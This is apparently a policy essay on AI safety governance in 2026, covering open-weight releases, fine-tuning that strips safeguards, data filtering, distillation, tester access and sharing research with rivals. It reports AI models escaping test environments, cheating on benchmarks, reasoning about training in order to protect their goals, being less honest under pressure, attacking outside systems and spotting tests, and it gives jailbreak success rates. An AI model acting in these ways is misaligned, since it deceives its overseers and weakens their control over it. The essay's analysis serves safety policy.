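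Both delays are also limited. Postponing pre-training does not stop a company from improving and selling the models it already has. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after its pause. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Two weeks gives researchers time to look for obvious problems, but METR needed six days at OpenAI just to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

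Other evidence suggests that the companies have mostly used their lead to keep developing more powerful AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening. The companies have not released the models that worry staff, but they built them before they knew how to make them safe enough to release. An unreleased model can also do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

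Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence gives other companies a reason to race. Anthropic's strategy is to stay near the front and get companies to compete on safety. Amodei says that when recruits tell rival employers they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those employers become more interested in that practice. He also says that the company has given up revenue and substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He adds that it could set the same example from second place, which would put less pressure on everyone else.

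Even OpenAI does not seem to think a company can solve this alone. In September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described its appeal for outside restraint in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On the same day as Amodei's November announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI gives up little by making these appeals until somebody acts on them. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) warns that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely whatever its leaders say.

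The US government also has a lead it could use to work on safety, but it did little of this in 2025. Rendall and colleagues describe federal dismissals early that year that included most of the government's AI staff, among them people working on safety. The new review framework and the bills in Congress suggest that attitudes changed in 2026, but this change also followed alarming events.

How useful a lead is also depends on how long alignment will take. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is nowhere near long enough, so he thinks an international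 agreement is probably necessary. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

Lifland keeps the buffer as a fallback. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. So he and Amodei both see value in holding a rival back, but they disagree about whether the time gained would be enough. That depends on how hard alignment is, which neither can yet measure.

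## Does a model stay safe once it spreads?

A developer can spend its whole lead making a model safer, but someone else who gets the weights can still undo that work by retraining the model.

### What can a developer do after release?

A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, change it overnight or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. The company may still fail to notice a problem, but it can act on any it finds.

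A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these powers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train a better-behaved successor, but it cannot take back the copies of K3 that people already have.

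How much this matters depends on the fault. Most businesses will want the repaired version of a model that cheats at its work, just as they want patches for faulty software, though they have to hear about it and install it. But criminals will keep the old version of a model that is too willing to help with hacking. Publishing a model therefore does more lasting damage to efforts to prevent misuse than to efforts to correct misalignment.

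Because later repairs are unreliable, the important checks have to come before a developer publishes a model's weights. The Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks for further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). After the weights became available for anyone to download, the security company Irregular found that the model still violated instructions in some of the company's tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

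### How easily does retraining remove safeguards?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, could undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken the refusals somewhat, so a business might damage a model's safeguards by accident.

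Qi and colleagues got these results with Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more basic weakness untouched and may move users to places where nobody supervises them. Gomes is right that the weakness would remain, but a hosting company has more ways to respond to it. It can inspect a customer's training examples, test the modified model, keep its own filters running and, if necessary, stop offering fine-tuning.

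Small modifications are also hard to regulate. Under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing to reach any such threshold. Gomes would build checks into chips to prove what they were running. But, as Gomes acknowledges, a job this small can run on older chips that lack these checks.

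Retraining can also damage alignment in the strict sense. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, some of the models then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, though nobody had trained them to do that. Someone who modifies a downloaded model for one narrow purpose may therefore change its behavior on other tasks, and the original developer's tests are no longer a good guide to that behavior.

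### Can safeguards resist tampering?

Developers would worry less about publishing weights if safeguards could survive retraining, but so far safeguards mostly cannot. According to Gomes, AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes, despite the techniques then available to prevent it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) still lists as the main drawbacks of open-weight models that their safeguards can be removed and that they cannot be recalled.

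Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes simulated tests in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but a large difference is plausible because part of Claude's protection comes from separate filters on Anthropic's computers, which customers cannot switch off. Even if Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 with equally good filters, an attacker could have run the weights without them.

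A more promising approach is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material at all. Refusal training leaves the ability in the model, and a little retraining can bring it out again. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, trained fairly small models from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These models resisted extensive retraining far better than models with other kinds of protection, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

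### What did Moonshot's filtering achieve?

In October 2026 Moonshot tried data filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, targeting hacking instead of biology. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before publishing the weights but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

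Moonshot then measured how often several models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Developers rarely publish a comparison like this, with and without filtering. It shows that filtering works, since it doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain, so the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

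The effect was probably small for two reasons. First, much of hacking is understanding and writing code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. A would-be bioterrorist may depend more on particular facts, which are easier to filter out. Second, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so filtering the later stages of training could not remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch, which would be very expensive for a model of this size.

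An outside test by AISI confirmed that the released model, K3.1 Pro, is still good at hacking even after its developer deliberately weakened it. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. In June, Anthropic had let only selected defenders use Mythos 5. By early November, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

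Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been available for at least three months. Under that rule, developers can publish models with more hacking ability whenever closed models improve. The rule can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but it sets no level that is too dangerous to publish. Moonshot may also have had its own government in mind, because a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

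Attackers can also choose another model, and according to Moonshot, DeepSeek's was already better at these tasks. Someone with the K3.1 Pro weights could try to train the missing skills back in. The scores do not show how hard that would be, but most criminals lack the resources to retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

Filtering also harms defenders, because a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for securing software. Moonshot says open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But weaker hacking skills limit the damage from misalignment as well as from misuse.

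### Do distilled models inherit safeguards or faults?

A distilled model learns only from the original's answers, so it doesn't copy the original's filters, which are separate systems. Refusals carry over only if whoever trains the copy includes them in the training data, and someone who wants a model that is better at programming has little reason to. Anthropic has a commercial interest in arguing that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but its reasoning is sound.

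Filters on the original can still limit what a copy learns, because nobody can train on an answer the filter blocked. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to train Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind at exploiting software flaws. If so, Fable's filters may have kept K3 from learning much of Fable's hacking ability. Any protection lasted only a few months, because further training made K3.1 Pro much better at these tasks.

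Faults can also spread through distillation. If the original model often reports unfinished tasks as finished, the copier's training data will contain examples of this unless someone removes them. Traits can even spread through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls or a tendency towards harmful advice, and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed any numbers with obvious associations and trained a second model on the rest, and the second model still picked up the trait.

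This hidden transfer worked only when both models came from the same base model, so it is a greater danger when a company distils its own large model into a cheaper version than when a Chinese developer copies Claude. A developer that starts from a different base model should mainly have to worry about faults that are visible in the answers it trains on. Toner and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* both doubt that distillation is the major factor in Chinese models' progress, so many of these models' faults may come from their developers' own training.

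### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how improving a model's alignment could make the world less safe. A developer may keep a very unreliable model to itself because releasing it would be bad for business. If alignment improves somewhat, the developer may decide to release the model while it is still too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this range of partial alignment a dangerous "valley".

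The valley exists because the developer bears only part of the harm. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and give its users $200 million in benefits. A serious failure would cost society $10 billion, of which the developer would pay $500 million.

| Chance of a serious failure | Developer's expected result from release | Does it release? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
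| 30% | Loses $50 million | No | Zero |
| 10% | Gains $50 million | Yes | Loses $700 million |
| 2% | Gains $90 million | Yes | Gains $100 million |

In this example, the developer releases the model once the risk is below 20 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 3 per cent. Reducing the risk from 30 to 10 per cent is a technical improvement, but it costs society $700 million on average because the developer then releases the model.

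The valley is narrower when the developer can recall the model. If the developer hosts the model and can switch it off in time to limit the damage to $1 billion, society's expected gain from the release is $200 million at a 10 per cent risk. A model can therefore be safe enough to host but not to publish.

Supporters of openness could fairly object that the example leaves out the benefits of openness. A model that anyone can run privately and adapt may be worth much more to society than $300 million, and larger benefits would also narrow the valley. The example also assumes that the developer knows the risk, but METR could not establish the risk with any confidence for Anthropic's models. A developer that underestimates the risk will release its model even earlier.

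It would be hard to prove that a real release fell into the valley, because that requires knowing that the developer would have held back a slightly worse model. But the argument holds as long as developers care about their own losses and do not pay for all the harm they cause, which is true of most industries.

Guest and colleagues expect alignment research to do a great deal of good if governments deal with such problems, and they do not conclude that it should stop. They suggest licensing, along with strong security to prevent a reckless group from stealing a model's weights and deploying it. Making developers pay for more of the damage would also help. In the example, a developer that had to pay the full $10 billion would release the model only when the risk was below 1 per cent. That is stricter than society would want, because the developer does not receive the users' benefits.

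They also worry that alignment work can create a false sense of security, so they want developers to keep the ability to correct a deployment that goes badly. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that ability when people know least about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Open weights as a research resource

Open weights also help people study alignment. With them, outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it in a controlled way and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. But a company can change or retire a hosted model during a study. Qi and colleagues did not need Meta's permission to test Llama 2, whereas Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any access beyond their agreement. AISI warns about misuse but also counts safety research among the benefits of open weights.

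GLM-5.3 has already been useful for this. While reading transcripts of standard tests, Højmark and Newman, two researchers publishing with Apollo Research, noticed that the model occasionally wrote that its present actions might become training data and so influence later models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). It sometimes took this into account in deciding what to do, although the tests did not mention training.

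This matters because a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that its goals aren't changed, then pursue them afterwards. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to think at length about what would earn a reward.

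Højmark and Newman may not have needed open weights to make this discovery, since they read the model's written reasoning, which a hosted service could also have shown them in full. But because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests or look inside the model for the source of the behaviour.

Published weights are less useful for learning how such behaviour develops. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers need to study it throughout training, while developers usually publish only the finished model. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, which outsiders could not have found by downloading a model. In some cases the model generated a request that OpenAI leave its outputs out of training. In others, it reasoned about what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

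A few non-profit laboratories, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish versions of their models from many points in training. These models are much weaker than frontier models, so they pose little risk of misuse, but they may be too weak to show the behaviour that worries Højmark and Newman.

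## Does restricting access make misalignment harder to find?

Anyone with enough computing power can study an open-weight model, but outsiders need permission to study a restricted one. A rule meant to keep a model from criminals or rival states can also keep it from people who would notice that it lies or exceeds its instructions. In 2026, a British testing institute, an EU agency and some of Anthropic's own staff temporarily lost access to models.

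### Foreign testers

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got access, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI had experience testing these models. In April it found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated network attack, and in July it saw Mythos 5 attack a stranger's software project.

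Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. British officials suspect that American AI companies are becoming protectionist to stay in step with the Trump administration. But ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a government spokesperson who pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. Anthropic may have withheld this one model for an ordinary reason.

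The suspicion looked stronger three weeks later, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The White House also wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

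If the policy covered every frontier model, it may explain what happened to Mythos 5.1, but it is harder to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished with that model. Nobody has publicly confirmed a link between the White House's request and Anthropic's earlier decision.

The administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on AISI's testing, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 therefore looks more like an exception than a lasting policy. But although AISI had regained access by December, it had no legal right to keep it. On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026)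 warned in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI could no longer take early access for granted.

Mythos 5.1 had some outside testing. Anthropic reports that a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which the company rated a low-severity incident. It also says the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. What AISI would have added is unknown, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by TNW, says it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes found weaknesses in earlier versions of the company's filters. That work concerned safeguards, but a second team that works differently is at least as useful for finding deception.

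The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later because of the American export order, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It still could not use Mythos 5.1, Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports.

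The export order lasted only 18 days, so it cannot directly account for most of that delay. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* says that both Anthropic and the US government restricted access. ENISA is mainly interested in the model's ability to find security flaws, so the delay probably did more harm to European cyber defence than to the search for misalignment.

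The EU has a stronger legal position than Britain. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can require access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. But if an American export order forbade access that European law required, the developer would have to break one of the laws or withdraw the model from Europe.

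Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more exclusions. He wrote on LinkedIn that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Britain could require testing before a developer sells a model there, but it would struggle to enforce that rule on a model offered only to American partners.

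### Foreign staff

The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. American export rules do not normally count permanent residents as foreign, so such a rule mostly affects people on temporary visas and people in overseas offices. AI companies employ many of both. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned theirs in the United States. Some of them will since have become permanent residents or citizens, so such a rule would affect a smaller share.

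A safety researcher who loses access to the newest model can still study an older or weaker one, but may miss the problem. In AISI's simulated scenarios, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, so a researcher with access only to Opus 4.8 would have seen a much milder problem.

The damage would also depend on where a company does its safety work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an order with the same terms covering a Gemini model could stop many of the people who test it from accessing it. The company could build an all-American team, as defence contractors do for secret projects, but that would take time, and the new team would have to learn what the old one already knew.

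Such rules respond to a real security problem, because an employee can steal weights or pass on methods. But nationality is a poor guide to who will do it. A company can limit who may copy the weights and log what everyone does, while still letting foreign staff question the model and read its reasoning. The June order did not distinguish between these kinds of access.

Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. The ban was too short to show whether it would slow safety research or drive researchers away. A permanent ban might do both, and it might especially deter researchers choosing between a job in San Francisco and one in London.

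### Models that stay inside the company

Researchers call a company's use of its own unreleased models "internal deployment". In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), one of the main works on the subject, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research worry that a company could use AI to automate its own research and pull far ahead without outsiders realising. A misaligned model could also exploit its privileged position, since it may be writing the code that trains its successor. They recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, decide which people and systems may use each model, and share some of this information with governments.

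According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that AI was already speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9, a company does in 30 days what would have taken 57 days without AI.

Limits on release do not stop any of this. Chatham House points out that restricting a model just before release does not slow frontier development. If a review delays the release by a month, the company may have the model to itself for another month.

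A longer internal period also delays the discovery of rare faults. Suppose a model sabotages 1 task in a million. If the company's staff give it 100,000 tasks a day, it will sabotage one about every ten days, and they may well miss it. If the public gives it 50 million tasks a day, it will sabotage about 50 a day, and somebody will probably complain.

Relying on public use to find faults is uncomfortable, because strangers bear the harm. A company can also read its internal transcripts more freely than its customers' data, and its engineers are better than most users at recognising sabotage. But tests before release are also flawed, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts, its Mythos preview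 privately considered whether it was being tested. The institute still considers these tests necessary, but would rely more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it in use and repeatedly renewing its authorisation. This seems a better compromise than keeping the model internal until it passes every test.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

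The EU's AI Act is less clear, because its duties mainly apply to models that a company places on the European market, and one of its recitals excludes some purely internal uses. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the rules may not cover a model that never goes on sale in Europe. In the United States, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If that duty covers unreleased models, it would apply to incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

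### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that if governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to unauthorised tools, foreign cloud services and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Gomes's first choice is open models on chips with built-in checks, but Gomes prefers restriction combined with monitored, subsidised computing to restriction alone.

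Displacement would matter for alignment because a developer can watch for failures in a model it hosts but not in downloaded copies. The argument is plausible, but much of Gomes's evidence for it is weak. For example, Gomes cites a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before the US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025. The case shows that buyers evade export controls, but not that evasion made the chips' use much harder to monitor, because the US government would not have been watching what they ran if Nvidia had sold them legally.

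Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows people getting around bans, but the bans came from employers and covered public tools, many of which their developers can monitor. The survey also doesn't separate evidence from suspicion, and it has no comparison group of organisations that allowed the tools.

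The third piece of evidence is the growth of open models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free programs let people run small ones on a home computer. People have other reasons to use open models, such as price, privacy and curiosity, so the growth is weak evidence about the effects of restriction. RUSI gives examples that fit the argument better. Singapore's national AI programme is building on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. But these customers might have chosen Chinese models even without American restrictions.

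Restricting access to a model can backfire if it drives enough people to unmonitored alternatives. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and its developer stops 80 of them, so 20 succeed. If the government closes the service, all 100 lose access, but some switch to an equally capable model that nobody monitors. The closure reduces misuse only if fewer than 20 people switch. If the alternative works only half as well, that threshold rises to 40.

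If the restricted model has open weights, nobody was monitoring the 100 people anyway, so pushing them towards another download loses little oversight. Gomes writes mainly about restrictions on open weights, but the displacement argument is stronger against restrictions on hosted models, such as the June order. It is strongest where the hosted service was well monitored and good open alternatives exist. Usage figures for Chinese open models from before, during and after the 18-day shutdown would test this argument more fairly than anything Gomes cites.

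### The precedent of intrusion software

Export rules have unintentionally covered defensive research before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, including the United States and most of Europe, that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies to control. In December 2013 they added to the lists tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

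The new entries covered systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, as well as the technology needed to develop it. A researcher who explains to a foreign software maker how to break into its product may be sharing that technology, and two colleagues of different nationalities who discuss a software flaw, even in the same office, may be sharing it too.

The EU adopted the controls at the end of 2014. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, it received over 250 comments, most of them critical. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how to comply with Japan's version of the rules. Researchers at the contest would have revealed flaws so that manufacturers could fix them.

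The United States shelved its proposal and went back to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable, joined the American delegation as a technical expert. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries narrowed the software entry and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. The United States did not bring its version into force until March 2022.

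The repair was sensible but took four years, and a frontier capability now stays scarce for only three to seven months. An AI rule would therefore need its exemption from the start. The exemption would also have to be broader, because a security researcher can describe a flaw without sharing a tool that exploits it, but someone testing a model for deception has to use the model itself.

### Letting testers in

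An obvious remedy is to exempt allied institutes by name. The June order at first had no exceptions for allies and no published criteria, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes, but within two weeks Lutnick had approved a list of American organisations. He could have put AISI on a similar list before issuing the order. American export rules already exempt some shipments to friendly governments.

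Individual researchers could get access through vetting. Anthropic lets organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply to use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI has a similar programme for cybersecurity. But these schemes are for people who want to use a model's abilities. Someone studying a model's honesty may also need its full reasoning, versions from earlier in training and the freedom to publish embarrassing results.

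RUSI supports graded access in principle but asks who sets the grades, on what published criteria, and how someone can challenge a refusal. It reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes recording and publishing every limit on an outside supervisor's access. Under such a rule, Anthropic itself would have had to disclose AISI's exclusion, which the public instead learned of from a newspaper.

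The best objection to this is that testers can leak and testing can itself cause harm. Vetted people can have their passwords stolen, or use the model's answers to train another model. According to AISI, its security team discovered the trouble with Mythos 5 in July when it noticed unusual transfers of data out of the institute's own research systems. A government that wanted to keep allied testers out could cite that incident.

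The right number of testers depends on how hard the faults are to find. The table assumes that each team has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, and that the teams work independently.

| Testing teams | Chance of finding an easy fault (50% per team) | Chance of finding a hard fault (5% per team) | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 10% |
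| 50 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 39% |

Three teams are enough to find an easy fault, and adding more mostly adds risk. But misbehaviour that a model hides is harder to find, so a fortieth team may still be worth adding. These figures are invented, and real teams are not fully independent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes already use AISI's testing software, Inspect, so the institutes may miss some of the same faults.

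Developers can also reduce the risk that each team of testers adds. Testers rarely need their own copy of the weights. They can work on the developer's computers, in an environment with no internet connection, while the developer logs their questions. This would protect the model from theft and keep it from harming people outside the test. However, the logs would also show the developer what the testers are looking for, which is a problem if they are investigating the developer.

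## Should rival states share alignment research while denying each other chips?

Cooperating with China is harder than cooperating with testers from allied countries, because China also builds frontier models and the United States tries to limit its access to the chips they require. But if a laboratory in either country lost control of a superhuman system, people in both countries would suffer, along with everyone else. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's systems to be aligned. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should work on AI safety both alone and with other countries.

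A method for aligning models can also make them more useful, which complicates sharing it with a rival. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. It made models better at following instructions, which helped turn them into commercial products. A similar method today might help a rival's army as much as its safety researchers. Explaining a method can also reveal how a company trains its models. Anthropic redacted METR's October evidence because it feared helping competitors, some of which are Chinese.

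### When does it pay to help a rival?

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough way to weigh these effects. As before, a state's own success counts as 1, disaster as 0 and a rival's success as 1 minus enmity. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of building superhuman AI first and China has a 20 per cent chance. The risk of disaster is 10 per cent if the United States is first and 30 per cent if China is. In this example, sharing American alignment research would cut China's risk to 10 per cent.

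| American enmity towards China | Expected value without sharing | Expected value with sharing | Rise in China's chance of winning that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.90 | No rise would |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.81 | About 4 percentage points |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | There is no gain to cancel |

At an enmity of 0.5, sharing is worthwhile as long as it does not speed China up much. If China's risk of disaster started at 50 per cent, the United States could accept a rise of about 9 points in China's chance of winning, so the case for sharing is strongest when the rival is most reckless. An official who considers a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster gains nothing from making that victory safer.

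These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that only the first system matters. A misaligned system that arrives second could also do terrible damage, which makes sharing more valuable, even to the hostile official. The calculation also assumes that China would use the research it received. A laboratory in a hurry might use only the parts that improve its product, which would make sharing less valuable.

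### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four risks of working with a rival. Joint research could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or it could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. And it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

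They then compare four areas of research. They judge verification and shared protocols less difficult than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against working on the harder two.

Verification means confirming a claim that someone has already made, such as that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset or used no more than a stated amount of compute. The inspector does not have to discover anything new about the model, so the work is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. However, an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a rival that helps to design a check may build in a way to cheat it. The researchers suggest developing the tools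 in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. They mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them together reveals little. The main worry is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

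Infrastructure covers shared software and computers. Sharing testing software like AISI's Inspect carries little risk. Sharing a research cluster carries much more, because a partner could sabotage it or use it to build something dangerous. A cluster large enough for Chinese scientists to work on frontier models would also conflict with chip controls.

Evaluations are risky to share because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing so can also be used to improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A test of hacking ability can also help a rival measure its progress on a cyberweapon. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share. Tests for deception are probably in between, since they reveal little about weapons but may reveal a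 good deal about how a company trains and monitors its models.

The study compares the risks of four areas and leaves their benefits for later work, but the safest areas may not be the most useful. For example, confirming how much compute went into a model does nothing to align it. The four areas also don't include training models to be aligned, where the dilemma is greatest. The study therefore supports sharing ways to check and report on AI systems, but is much less informative about sharing alignment methods.

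### Permissive action links

Supporters of sharing often point to the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating without authorisation. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons on the territory of allies and feared that someone might use them without the president's order. It also feared unauthorised use of Soviet weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted.

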